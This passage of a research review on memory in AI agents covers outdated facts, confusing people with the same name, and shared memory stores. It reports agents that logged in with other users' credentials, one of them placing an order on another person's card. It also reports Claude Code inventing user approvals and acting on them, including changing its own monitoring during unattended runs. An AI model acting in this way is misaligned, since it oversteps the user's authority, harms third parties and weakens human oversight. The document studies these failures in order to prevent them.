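| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| Mem0 | 8.3 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

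Models often recognised a change when asked about it but didn't act on it. Qwen3.5 recognised 76% of the direct conflicts but accounted for only 39% in practical requests. Models did worst with false assumptions. Even Gemini, which recognised 92% of the direct conflicts, rejected the false assumption in only 30% of them. Some of these failures are mild, since a person with a broken leg might still want their bike maintained, but an assistant that remembers the injury should probably mention it.

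Chao and colleagues looked for the cause in two Qwen3.5 models by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text as it processes later text. The models gave little weight to the old conversation while processing the new one. They seemed to combine the two only when asked a question, and correct answers to practical requests tended to coincide with more attention to the new conversation. These are correlations, so they don't establish why the models failed.

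The tested models date from March 2026 or earlier. The large gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 also suggests that this ability varies widely among strong models, so results for one are weak evidence about another.

### Working out what a change affects

LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems in the test, had the new information among its top 20 search results for 77.5% of both the direct questions and those with false assumptions. Even when the information was there, LightMem failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of those with false assumptions.

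Much of the problem began when LightMem saved the new information. In 60.5% of cases, the old record was among the three it retrieved for comparison, but it marked only 3.3% of those old records for an update. Both versions therefore stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMem to make that decision explicitly:

1. After each conversation, a language model extracts possible changes to the user's situation.
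2. The software looks for older records about the same thing and about other things the change might affect. A broken leg would lead it to check records about commuting.
3. The model decides whether to keep each old record, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. When a question arrives, the system answers from active records and rejects assumptions that rely on stale ones.

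CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's average from 8.7% to 68.0%, which is strong evidence that decisions made in advance can help a weak model. Most of its advantage over Gemini came from questions containing false assumptions. Gemini, which read the whole history, did better on practical requests, the kind closest to how people normally use an assistant. It scored 71% against CUPMem's 32% on direct conflicts and 55% against 43% on propagated ones. The study didn't test CUPMem running on Gemini, so it can't separate the effect of retiring facts early from that of the model.

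CUPMem also relies on predefined slots. The researchers designed the slots separately from the benchmark's topics and fixed them before testing, but both the slots and the topics cover familiar areas of everyday life. The LongMemEval results suggest that the method would be harder to use without predefined slots.

Temporary changes are also difficult to handle. The broken leg will heal, and the user may start cycling again without telling the assistant. If the software has marked the commute stale, something has to prompt it to check again. A model that reads both messages six months later could infer that the injury has probably healed.

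Some changes never come up in conversation. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) tested agents with web search on requests for recommendations where a recent event had ruled out an obvious choice, such as a museum that had temporarily closed. Agents did up to 27.5 points worse when the request didn't mention the event than when the question asked about it directly. In more than half of the failures, they hadn't searched to check whether the relevant fact had changed.

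Pruthi's test concerns public events, but the same problem can affect personal records. If Alex moves the standup in a shared calendar and nobody tells the assistant, its memory will still contain the old time, 9:30. The safest approach is to look up the time in the calendar when it matters and use memory only to identify which meeting the user means.

### What would settle the dispute

Present evidence suggests that a memory store should retire an old record only when the match is clear. If the match is uncertain, the store should keep both versions active and show their dates, because a model can sometimes recover from a missed merge but has no access to what a false merge has hidden. The original messages should stay in the history so that someone can undo a mistake.

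A fair comparison would give each approach the same messages and the same leading model. One version of the prompt would contain every relevant record with its date, and another only the active ones. A third would include old records marked as replaced, which Poikarayil and colleagues suggest but don't test. If the model answered equally well with all three, retiring records early would mainly save time and money. If it kept using outdated facts, even when they were marked, the case for removing them would be much stronger.

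The questions should cover temporary changes, unannounced changes, and past values such as the old standup time. The researchers should record both what reached the prompt and whether the answer was right. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the store held only the correct time or the agent saw two times and guessed right.

None of this would show how the approaches work for real people. Deng and Sinchaisri say that neither public dataset they used represents a real user's store, and that their experiments don't measure benefit to users. Both the 70.3% figure and the value of retiring records depend on how often facts change, and in synthetic tests the designers choose that rate.

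Researchers could ask consenting users to review samples from their own memory stores. Users would say whether each retired record had been replaced by the new one, and whether both records in each pair of similar active records still held. This would measure how often users experience false and missed merges. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, because a user can correct an assistant that gives an outdated time but is unlikely to notice that it has stopped using a room number that was still right.

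## When a record is used for the wrong person

An accurate, up-to-date record can still cause trouble if an agent connects it with the wrong person. Suppose the user who was writing to Alex Chen about the standup also knows an Alex Rivera. If the assistant puts Rivera's meeting time into the message to Chen, Chen may turn up at the wrong hour. No secret has got out, because the user was entitled to see both times.

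An agent can also know whom a record is about and still use it for someone who doesn't own it. Suppose Bob asks an assistant that serves his whole office to change his flight, and it logs in to the airline with Alice's password. The record is correct and is about Alice, but the assistant shouldn't have used it for Bob.

Giving each user a separate store would protect Alice. It wouldn't help with the two Alexes, because both are in the same user's store.

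### Two people called Alex

Besides testing for outdated facts, Deng and Sinchaisri used their synthetic messages to check how often a prompt contained a value belonging to someone else with the same first name. This happened in 145 of 1,200 prompts (12.1%), even though the store had retired every outdated value. In 94 of the 145, the search ranked the right fact first and the other person's fact lower, so a test of only the top result would have missed these errors.

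Their remedy gives each candidate $c$ for an ambiguous name a score. When the user is writing to one person, the score is

$$\psi(c)=I(c)+A(c)+0.25\cdot 2^{-d(c)/30}$$

Here $I(c)$ is 1 if $c$ is the person the user is writing to, and 0 otherwise. $A(c)$ measures association as the share of the recipient's links in the memory graph that lead to $c$. The last term measures recency, where $d(c)$ is the number of days since the store last recorded a fact about $c$. This term is at most 0.25 and halves every 30 days.

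The software then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(c)=\frac{\exp(\psi(c)/T)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(\psi(c')/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is 0.5. A lower temperature would favour the leading candidate more strongly.

Suppose the user is writing to Alex Chen, who also came up in a message today. Chen scores 1 for being the recipient and 0.25 for recency, which makes 1.25. Alex Rivera accounts for a fifth of Chen's links and last came up 30 days ago, so Rivera scores 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325. Chen's probability is

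$$\frac{e^{2.5}}{e^{2.5}+e^{0.65}}\approx 0.86$$

The software keeps facts about Chen and facts that mention neither Alex, and drops the facts about Rivera.

The decision is closer when the user is writing to Grace about "Alex", because neither Alex is the recipient. If Chen accounts for half of Grace's links and Rivera for a tenth, and both came up today, Chen's probability is only 0.69. A developer could have the software return nothing when it is this unsure, but that can leave many requests without a memory. When Deng and Sinchaisri required a probability of at least 0.7, the software returned no memory for 25.7% of the requests in the main test, compared with only 0.2% when the minimum was 0.5.

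They compared the score with a strict filter that keeps only facts about the recipient. These are the percentages for each method:

| Method | Prompts with another person's value | Clean prompts | Current value found for a third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity check | 12.1 | 87.7 | 98.5 |
| Strict filter | 0 | 99.8 | 2.0 |
| Identity score | 3.2 | 96.7 | 98.5 |

The strict filter looks best when the user mentions only the recipient. When the user mentioned someone else, it found the current value for only 2.0% of requests, so it would be nearly useless for telling Grace when Alex is free. The identity score leaves some errors but still works for third people. It also produced slightly more clean prompts than asking the small model Qwen2 7B to choose between the candidates (96.9% against 93.1% on the same requests).

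### Two people stored as "john"

The score requires the store to list the candidates separately, for instance as "Alex Chen" and "Alex Rivera". LoCoMo, a public benchmark of long conversations, often gives only first names, and three of its ten conversations have a speaker called John. Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten conversations into one store and asked questions about the speakers who shared a name. In 54.3% of cases, the prompt contained a fact from the conversation of another speaker with the same name.

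The identity score couldn't reduce this because the store had saved every John as "john", leaving only one candidate to score. Filtering by the person in question reduced the figure to 30.1%. The filter lost no correct answers, but only because LoCoMo's questions are about the speakers themselves. Using only the people each speaker talked about left the figure at 54.8%.

These rates don't apply to an ordinary personal assistant, because few people would have a memory store full of conversations between strangers. A company's shared assistant could have a store more like that. Giving each person a permanent identifier when the software saves the first record about them wouldn't fully solve the problem. The software would still have to work out which John a new message is about, and a wrong guess would attach the wrong identifier to the record.

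### Does exposure count as harm?

Most prompts that contained another person's value did not visibly harm the reply. In one set of 240 requests, 12.5% of prompts contained such a value, but Qwen2 7B wrote it in only 1.3% of its replies. The right value was usually in the prompt too, and the model used that one.

Models did much worse when the right value was missing. Deng and Sinchaisri made a harder test in which people with the same first name had nearly identical records, and a third of the requests had no answer in the store. Two small models gave another person's value in about a third of their replies, nearly always when the store had no answer. The identity score didn't help, because it is used to choose between people and doesn't show whether the store has an answer. A rule that returned nothing unless a record matched both the person and the kind of fact raised correct replies to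 97% or more, but it relied on a list of the six kinds of fact in the test.

Researchers disagree about whether an exposure that never affects a reply counts as a failure. Liu, who argues for checking permissions before building the prompt, treats the exposure itself as the failure. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of privacy in shared agents, likewise counts a violation whenever a fact reaches a user who shouldn't have it, including through the memory of that user's agent.

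This is the right standard for a password or a medical record. Alice never agreed to have her password in Bob's session, and once it is there, the agent can pass it to other software. But if this were the only measure, a store that exposes meeting times would look as bad as one that leads agents to spend other people's money, and a developer couldn't tell whether a change had made the agent any safer.

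### Another user's login in the prompt

*Whose Credential Is It?* measures exposure and harm separately. The researchers used AppWorld's simulated apps, where they could check which account an agent used and whether that account had changed. They split the probability of harm into three parts:

$$\Pr[S]=\Pr[E]\cdot\Pr[B\mid E]\cdot\Pr[S\mid B]$$

$E$ is the exposure of another user's login, $B$ (behaviour) is the agent acting in that user's account, and $S$ (change of state) is the account being different at the end. The formula holds if an agent can enter someone else's account only with a login from its prompt and nothing else can change that account. Both conditions are true in AppWorld. A study that measures only exposure in effect assumes that $\Pr[B\mid E]$ is 1.

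The researchers filled a shared store with 763 logins from 99 simulated users. With their main settings, the top five notes retrieved included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 combinations of search method, query and note style, this share ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only a separate store for each user eliminated these leaks.

Although the store almost constantly exposed other people's logins, agents rarely used them. DeepSeek's model used another user's login in none of 60 tasks when each note described the session that the login came from, and in three when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in none of 30 tasks.

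That changed when the researchers gave the agent only the top note and presented it as the user's own record. DeepSeek then used another person's login in 34 to 36 of 60 tasks, depending on the run, and Sonnet did so in 19 of 30.

### A test built to go wrong

The researchers then designed a high-risk test to study the effect of wording. They took an accurate memory of a user's logins and replaced one with another user's valid login for the same app. In the riskiest version, the list began "Credentials recorded in my previous sessions" and included permission for the agent to use them directly. The only sign of a problem was that the username didn't match the name and contact details at the top of the prompt.

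The agent could always look up the user's real password through another tool. These are the numbers of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the other person's account:

| Wording of the stored login | DeepSeek | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without an owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Record with the owner's name at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
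| The same, with a warning about other users | 1 | 16 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Note about an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Note about an earlier session, owner named | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the riskiest wording, each model misused the login in 28 to 33 of its 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 4 to 15 of them. The second count leaves out runs in which the agent only read someone's data, which was most of the misuse in Gmail.

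The test removed the user's own login, supplied exactly one alternative and encouraged the agent to use it, so these figures don't show how often agents misuse accounts in practice. AppWorld also gave the agent no way to ask the user. With the user's own login back in the list, misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and 0 for Sonnet. With three other people's logins instead of one, it fell to 10 for DeepSeek and 3 for Sonnet.

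Still, an agent that searches a shared store could easily fail to retrieve the user's own login. For 79.5% of the required apps, searches of the store of 763 logins returned only other people's notes. A harness that trims search results to save space could then leave only one login in the prompt, belonging to the wrong person.

### The purchase that passed every check

Measuring only whether the agent completes its task can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, an agent passed AppWorld's official check after using another person's account.

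In one of them, Andrew Brown asked for a pair of gift-wrapped earbuds. DeepSeek logged in to Amazon as Katie Simpson, even though the line with the login ended with her name. It placed a $230 order with her saved card and shipped it to her saved address. All nine of AppWorld's tests passed. The researchers found the order only because they compared Katie's account before and after the run.

Agents seldom noticed such mistakes themselves. In a related set of tasks, DeepSeek checked the logged-in account's profile in 12 of 98 runs with a wrong login, and Sonnet did so in 5 of 116.

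### What the owner's name prevents

Naming the owner prevented almost all misuse when the name was in the sentence about the login. The researchers compared "Earlier session: logged into Gmail" with "Earlier session for Norman Smith: logged into Gmail", keeping everything else the same. Across all seven models and two sets of tasks, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Grok contributed almost nothing to that drop because they hardly ever misused the version without a name.

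When the usernames were phone numbers, DeepSeek and Sonnet each misused unnamed notes in 17 of 35 runs and named notes in none, so the models weren't simply matching names with email addresses.

The form of the label mattered too. When the owner's name came at the end of a record, DeepSeek misused the login in 23 runs and Sonnet in 28. When the line started with "owner=" and the name, those counts fell to 4 and 3. A general instruction to use only the requester's logins helped much less than putting the owner's name in the sentence. It reduced misuse of unlabelled records from 31 to 13 runs for DeepSeek and from 31 to 25 for Sonnet.

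Naming the owner had a small downside. When memory held only the user's own logins, agents given notes that named the owner completed three to five fewer tasks out of 35, depending on the model, than agents with no memory. They also more often looked up passwords they already had, but they did this just as much with unnamed notes in the same style. Putting the owner's name at the start of an ordinary record largely avoided the extra lookups.

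A name in the note doesn't always protect the password either. Sonnet combined the requester's username with the other person's password in two of its 35 runs with named notes. The login failed, but the attempt sent that password to the service.

### When the owner's name is wrong

Agents are also more likely to act on a mistake when it appears in a label. When the researchers changed the notes to name the requester as the owner of the other person's login, DeepSeek misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. When the false name was in a label at the start of a record, DeepSeek misused the login in 32 runs and Sonnet in 30, about as often as with no label.

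An unproven claim in the prompt could also lead an agent to use another person's account despite a correct label. When the researchers added a sentence in which the requester claimed to be authorised to manage the account, DeepSeek used it in 9 of 10 runs and Sonnet in 8 of 10. Neither did so without the sentence. Such a claim might be true, since assistants do manage other people's mail, but the agents didn't check it. The impostor who called himself Chris succeeded in much the same way.

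The harness therefore has to take the owner's name from the sign-in when it saves the record. Adding the name later is unreliable. A language model given a list of all 99 users identified the owners of 69% of notes that lacked a name, but it identified none when the usernames were phone numbers.

### Habits that pass from one user to another

A harmless record saved from one person's session can also affect another person's results. Suppose one user of a hospital's database agent asks how many patients there were last year, and the agent correctly counts the calendar year. A colleague asks the same question but explains that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent saves that definition. When a third person asks the original question, the agent uses the colleague's definition and gives the wrong number.

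Yang and colleagues, in *No Attacker Needed*, studied such accidents with GPT-4o. They wrote 34 conventions that were reasonable for one user, then gave the agent related tasks from other users. The conventions fell into three types:

- a meaning, such as the definition of "last year"
- a way of transforming data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers
- a procedure, such as leaving out messages with links when counting a person's activity

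A convention saved from one user spoiled the result for another in 59.6% and 70.7% of runs on two sets of hospital records, and in 57.4% of runs in a simulated Slack workspace. In one Slack example, a user and the agent had agreed to use the "general" channel only for official announcements. When another user later asked the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, the agent posted it in a smaller one.

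The researchers chose conventions that could cause errors, matched them with related tasks and kept only the tasks that the agent could do correctly without the conventions. The rates therefore show how easily a convention spreads under those conditions. Ordinary office work would probably produce far fewer errors. GPT-4o is also an old model.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal conventions before the agent saved each interaction. This reduced the error rate in Slack from 57% to 6%. It worked less well on the hospital records, where the rates fell from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The hospital agent also saved the code it had written, and the clean-up removed the explanation of a convention but left the code that applied it.

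Users would struggle to notice these errors. On one set of hospital records, 98% of the failures before the clean-up were wrong answers and 2% were missing answers. The errors harmed no one's privacy, and the third user may never learn that a colleague's definition affected the answer.

### What users gain from sharing memory

Keeping every user's records apart would avoid the errors that sharing causes, but it can also deprive users of what an agent learned while working for somebody else. ShareMem, the system in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, shares experience but keeps preferences private. On average, it did better than separate memories in all three tests. On websites that were new to a user's agent, sharing raised the proportion of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains were 1.25 to 2.46 points on personal service tasks such as deliveries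 and travel, and 0.16 to 2.91 points on coding.

The benefit depended on how much the user's own agent already knew. The researchers varied how often an agent had its own experience of a website, using the model Qwen 3.6:

| Tasks where the user's agent already knew the site | Gain from sharing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 |
| 49.6% | 1.30 |
| 98.8% | −0.13 |

Sharing is therefore most useful to newcomers, but it also spreads bad examples. Replacing human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, including failed ones, lowered the score by 5.90 points when agents shared memories and by only 1.53 points when their memories were separate.

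The researchers also tried sharing preferences. They labelled each one with its user, marked other people's preferences as weak hints and reserved at least seven of ten places for the current user where possible. With every model, this did worse on average than ShareMem on both tests that involved preferences.

Some agents applied other people's preferences despite the labels. The researchers examined failed tasks in which the agent had seen such preferences, and confirmed this mistake in 3.45% of the failures on service tasks and 3.38% on coding. For Gemma 4 on coding, the figure was 10.69%. These are shares of failures, so the share of all tasks would be lower. The researchers confirmed a case only when a language model gave three matching verdicts, so they may have missed some.

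### Deciding who should get each lesson

*Who Remembers What?* gives the most direct comparison between separate stores and names inside a shared one. Its system, MIXUA, has a level of memory for each user, each agent and each user-agent pair, and a fourth for everybody. To protect private information, MIXUA first divides each session into reusable and protected parts, which go to separate writers. The writer that sees the protected part can save only to that user's own memory.

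The researchers tested it with seven agents on coding and spreadsheet tasks. In the first round only, users stated how they wanted their summary documents written, so the agents had to remember. The single shared store could still hold personal preferences, because its entries could name the user they applied to.

| Memory | Gain in tasks passed, in points | Preferences followed on new tasks | Checks that found a preference in another user's memory |
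|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each user and agent | 4.3 | 79% | – |
| One store for everybody | 13.2 | 12% | 5.5% |
| MIXUA, simple writer | 16.3 | 90% | 3.6% |
| MIXUA, writer that can inspect the store | 14.0 | 84% | 0.9% |

The gain is relative to having no memory. The shared store helped agents do the work but almost never led to documents that matched the user's preferences, even though it could label each preference with a person's name. MIXUA still followed 78% of preferences when limited to about 23,000 characters of memory, compared with about 40,000 for the shared store, so extra space in the prompt doesn't explain its advantage. The shared store's search matched lessons to tasks by situation, so one person's document preferences were searched alongside everyone else's, which probably made the right ones hard to find.

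At most 0.02% of checks found a planted private fact, such as an item from a loan application, where another user could read it. But preferences leaked, so the division between reusable and protected material isn't perfect. Agents with the simple writer's memory opened files containing private facts in about a quarter of attempts, compared with 8% for agents without memory. MIXUA cost about 11 times as much per task as no memory with the simple writer, and about four times as much with the other writer.

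### Separate stores or labelled records

The evidence favours keeping private records in separate stores rather than relying on labels. A label helps only if it is correct, close enough to the record for the model to use it, and not overridden by anything else in the prompt. Separate stores avoid these problems by keeping other people's records out of the prompt. Passwords probably shouldn't be in a language model's memory at all, because the harness can log in without showing them to the model.

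However, separate stores can make agents less useful. In PiSAs, Gupta and colleagues simulated teams that shared agents in 265 scenarios, such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. Dividing the data between users' agents greatly reduced privacy violations, but largely because the agents shared less information overall, including information they needed. Every design that reduced violations also made the agents less useful, even though each task could be completed without revealing anything improper.

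A memory store may also need to separate groups of agents working for the same customer. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a store that was supposed to do this but only kept different customers apart. When an agent requested a record by its identifier, the software checked only the customer, so the agent could read another group's record. After a fix on 31 May 2026, all 36 repeat attempts to read another group's records failed.

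A partition also doesn't correct a record that is already in the wrong place. If something Grace said on Nadia's laptop was stored as Nadia's, the agent may repeat it to Nadia as a fact about her. Lin and colleagues describe research in which agents mentioned or assumed personal details, and the users' replies then strengthened the stored profile. A mistaken detail could become established in the same way if Nadia doesn't correct it.

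So labels are still necessary inside each store. The agent needs the subject's identifier to tell Alex Chen from Alex Rivera, and the author's identifier to recognise that a statement in Nadia's store came from Grace. Lessons in a shared store need a note of when they apply, such as whose definition of "last year" a piece of code uses. Yang and colleagues suggest this kind of label but didn't test it.

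Nadia's remark about Tom's Fridays is harder to place, because she meant it only for Grace. The harness could save it in Grace's store, with Nadia as the author and Tom as the subject. Grace's agent would then find it when Grace booked the interviews, but a curious colleague's agent would not. MIXUA can keep a lesson with the user it came from or open it to everybody, but it has no level for sharing a lesson with one chosen colleague.

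Someone or something also has to decide that Grace is the right recipient. Nadia said she was, but people often don't say who should receive information, and they don't always agree about who should know what. When Gupta and colleagues asked people which users should have access to a fact, the answers matched the benchmark's labels 80.6% of the time.

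## When an agent's own words are remembered as someone else's

An agent writes much of the text in its conversations, including questions, guesses and proposals that nobody accepts. Suppose the scheduling agent offers to set up Grace's interviews by video, and she changes the subject. If its memory later lists video interviews as her preference, the agent has credited Grace with its own idea. A similar mix-up can happen within a single session, when an agent follows an instruction that it wrote.

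### How a conversation marks who is speaking

A chat app shows each message separately, but the model receives one continuous text. The harness gives every message a role, usually system (standing instructions), user, assistant (the model's own replies) or tool (results from other software). A chat template joins the messages together and marks each one's role with a short marker in the text. The model has learned in training to treat what follows a user marker as a request and to write only the assistant's part.

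The same words can therefore have different effects depending on whose they appear to be. Suppose the agent has asked whether to cancel Friday's interviews, and the next line is "Yes, cancel them all." That line gives permission if it is labelled as the user's, but if it is labelled as the assistant's, the agent has only answered its own question. If the harness attaches the wrong label, or the model writes a user turn itself, the agent's proposal appears to be an instruction from Grace.

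The user role also covers more than what a person types. In Claude Code, results from helper agents arrive as "user-role messages" with identifying tags, according to *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's code. The harness assigns the role, and developers can change it. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) changed Claude Code so that text an add-on attaches to a prompt stays in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message.

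Models differ in how much they use these labels. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put identical messages under the assistant, user and system labels in 25 models. In 13 of them, messages under the assistant label had a distinctive internal representation, and seven of those 13 could also identify the message as their own. Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 0.77 that it had written a message with the assistant label, and at most 0.07 for the same text under another label.

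The models may not have written any of these messages, so the test shows whether a model follows the label, not whether it remembers writing the message. When Li and colleagues replaced the internal mark with the values from the user version, the models almost entirely stopped claiming the message. The opposite edit made them claim a user's message more often, though only slightly in some models. A wrong label could therefore make a model sincerely report the wrong author.

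Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by style than by role labels.

### An agent that approved its own typos

In January 2026 the programmer Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview an article and list its five worst typos or errors. Claude found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the article with the typos in it. When Dwyer questioned this, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" and then corrected and republished the article. In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) mentions routinely running such agents with permission checks switched off, which means a false approval can do more damage.

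The other case was harmless. Claude had not found all the flights Dwyer wanted and asked whether to search again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and promising to check the missing routes manually.

A follow-up in April, *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), collects examples from other users. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an expensive AI processor, and then attributed the instruction to the user. In another, it asked whether to commit its progress (save it to the project's history) and then treated its own words as approval.

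*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the problem in unattended agents that were checking on training runs in a loop. Between checks, Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message beginning with "Human" and then acted on it. Some of these messages asked for changes to the monitoring, and Claude made those changes. The post's examples come from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

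A commenter's example shows how an invented message could enter long-term memory. Claude offered to commit some work and update CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that Claude Code loads in later sessions. It then wrote an approval in the user's name that also specified a new default setting "going forward". The user interrupted before Claude changed anything. If the user had been away, Claude might have saved the invented preference as a standing instruction.

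Another commenter worried that a model could invent permission for a shortcut, such as skipping a test, and so appear obedient while cheating. These cases contain no evidence of this.

These are all user reports, so they don't show how common the fault is. Dwyer suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. A made-up "yes" to something the user wanted anyway would probably go unnoticed.

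### Did the harness or the model make the mistake?

Dwyer initially blamed the harness. If the harness had labelled Claude's internal text as a user message, the conversation Claude received would have shown Dwyer giving the order, which would explain Claude's confident denial.

Harnesses make mistakes of this general kind. In *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, a user of Cursor, another coding tool, found an internal notice about a finished task in their message box. Cursor's staff said the notice had not been sent. If the user had pressed send, though, the harness would presumably have passed it to the model as the user's message.

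Other evidence suggests that the model is the cause. After publishing the April article, Dwyer added that people had seen similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was close to the model's length limit. Separate companies are unlikely to have all written the same harness bug. In August 2026, *What Claude saw below* described Claude inventing a dialogue between a "Human" and an "Assistant" that included the writer's own research, which was in Claude's saved memory.

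A model can write the user's side of a chat because its early training teaches it to continue any kind of text. Later training makes it very likely to stop after its own reply, but doesn't remove this ability.

A case from May 2026 involved both kinds of mistake. A Cursor user running Opus 4.7 found several messages they had never sent, including one in Chinese that meant "I choose B". In the discussion *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The program sometimes prompted the model to continue a reply as if it had been interrupted, when it was already complete. The model also copied the tags around user messages into its own output, which could make that output look like a real user message.

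The two faults can also combine, when the model writes a user's line and the harness fails to stop it. A log of the raw requests would settle most cases because, unlike screenshots of the finished chat, it would show whether the model produced the words and which role the harness gave them in the next request. If Dwyer's log had "Please deploy" under the assistant label, the harness labelled it correctly and Claude misread the label.

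### Anthropic's response

The closest thing to a response from Anthropic seems to be one line in Claude Code's July 2026 release notes. Notices about background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred, which is meant to prevent Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". So the company knew that such approvals occurred, but it's unclear from the note whether the model or the harness produced them. The change should help when a notice arrives while Claude is waiting for an answer, but it may not help in a case like Dwyer's typos, where there was no obvious sign of such a notice.

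In April, Anthropic published an engineering report on a different fault, in which Claude Code kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Claude kept working but remembered less and less of why it had chosen its actions, which Anthropic linked to forgetfulness and repetition. Losing that reasoning could plausibly also make it harder for Claude to recognise a decision as its own, but this is speculation.

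It isn't clear whether current versions still invent user messages. Claude Code's release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 list no fix, and the reports that give dates involve models older than Claude Fable 5.2, which Claude Code added on 9 November. Cursor's staff later said the repeated "continue" messages had become much less common, but they were still tracking the fake user messages.

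Anthropic's API accepts system messages in the middle of a conversation, so a harness doesn't have to send its own notices under the user's role.

### From a suggestion to a preference in three sessions

Correct role labels don't help if a memory system drops them when it summarises the conversation. Here is how the agent's suggestion might become Grace's preference:

1. Grace asks for three interview slots. The agent finds them and asks whether to make the interviews video calls, since two candidates live far away. Grace replies only that Thursday suits her. Afterwards, the model that writes memories saves "Grace prefers video interviews."
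2. Two weeks later, Grace asks the agent to arrange another interview. With that record in its prompt, the agent sets up a video call and tells her that it has done so "as you prefer". Grace is in a hurry and replies "Thanks." The memory writer saves "Grace confirmed that she prefers video interviews."
3. A month later, Grace asks the agent to invite the finalists "in the usual way". It sends them video links, although she wanted them to see the office. When she complains, the agent tells her that she confirmed this preference herself.

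The first record left out that the agent had made the suggestion and that Grace hadn't answered. The second was worse, because the agent's own mistake had produced what looked like new evidence. Rules for retiring outdated facts wouldn't help, since Grace never said anything that conflicted with the record.

An agent can store guesses and hearsay as facts in the same way, through a small change in wording. It might record "Tom may be moving to Leeds" as "Tom is moving to Leeds", or save a colleague's rumour about Tom without the colleague's name.

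### How often memory writers drop the source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested this with 350 pairs of customer service conversations. The conversations in each pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task. The user stated the claim in one version, while in the other it came from the assistant or a tool and the user never adopted it. For example, either the user gave their home city, or a search result mentioned a third party's report of it. A memory writer that ignores where a claim came from would save both as "The user's home city is Asterhaven."

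Seven models each wrote memories using seven sets of instructions, most adapted from real memory systems such as Mem0 and Letta. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model took at least one claim that the user hadn't made or accepted and saved it as an unqualified fact, decision, preference or rule. In the remaining combination, the model saved none of these claims.

On average, the models saved 26.0% of the claims that the user hadn't adopted. They dropped the source from about two-thirds of those, or 17.8% of the total. The 17.8% figure is low mainly because the models didn't save most of the claims. When the instructions forced them to save the claim, the share saved without a source rose to 55.8%.

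How often saved claims lost their source depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. One set told the model not to add information about sources, and 96% of the saved claims lost theirs. This fell to 50% with another set, which asked the model to record the assistant's ideas as recommendations. When the researchers forced the models to save the claim but also asked them to preserve who said it and whether the user had agreed, 9.9% of all the claims lost their source.

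Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the models. That conclusion seems too strong, because the added instruction reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors from 197 to 2 out of 350. GPT-5.4 mini still made 104 errors, so a better instruction may nearly eliminate the problem for some models but not for others.

### What agents do with a record that has lost its source

The researchers then gave agents a record and a task that depended on it, such as updating a profile. The table shows how often the agents took the action, as a percentage of cases:

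| What the agent saw | User had not authorised it | User had authorised it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with its source described in words | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim with an authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with both | 2.7 | 53.9 |

With the claim alone, agents acted about equally often whether or not the user had authorised the action, because the records were identical in both cases. A general warning made agents more cautious about everything. Only the label led them to treat the two cases very differently.

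However, the labels came with a rule explaining what each one permitted, while the descriptions in words did not. An agent that reads "A third-party report says" learns where a claim came from, but not whether it may act on it. Some of the gap between 40.5% and 5.8% may therefore be due to the rule instead of the label. Adding the same rule to the descriptions would be an easy way to check.

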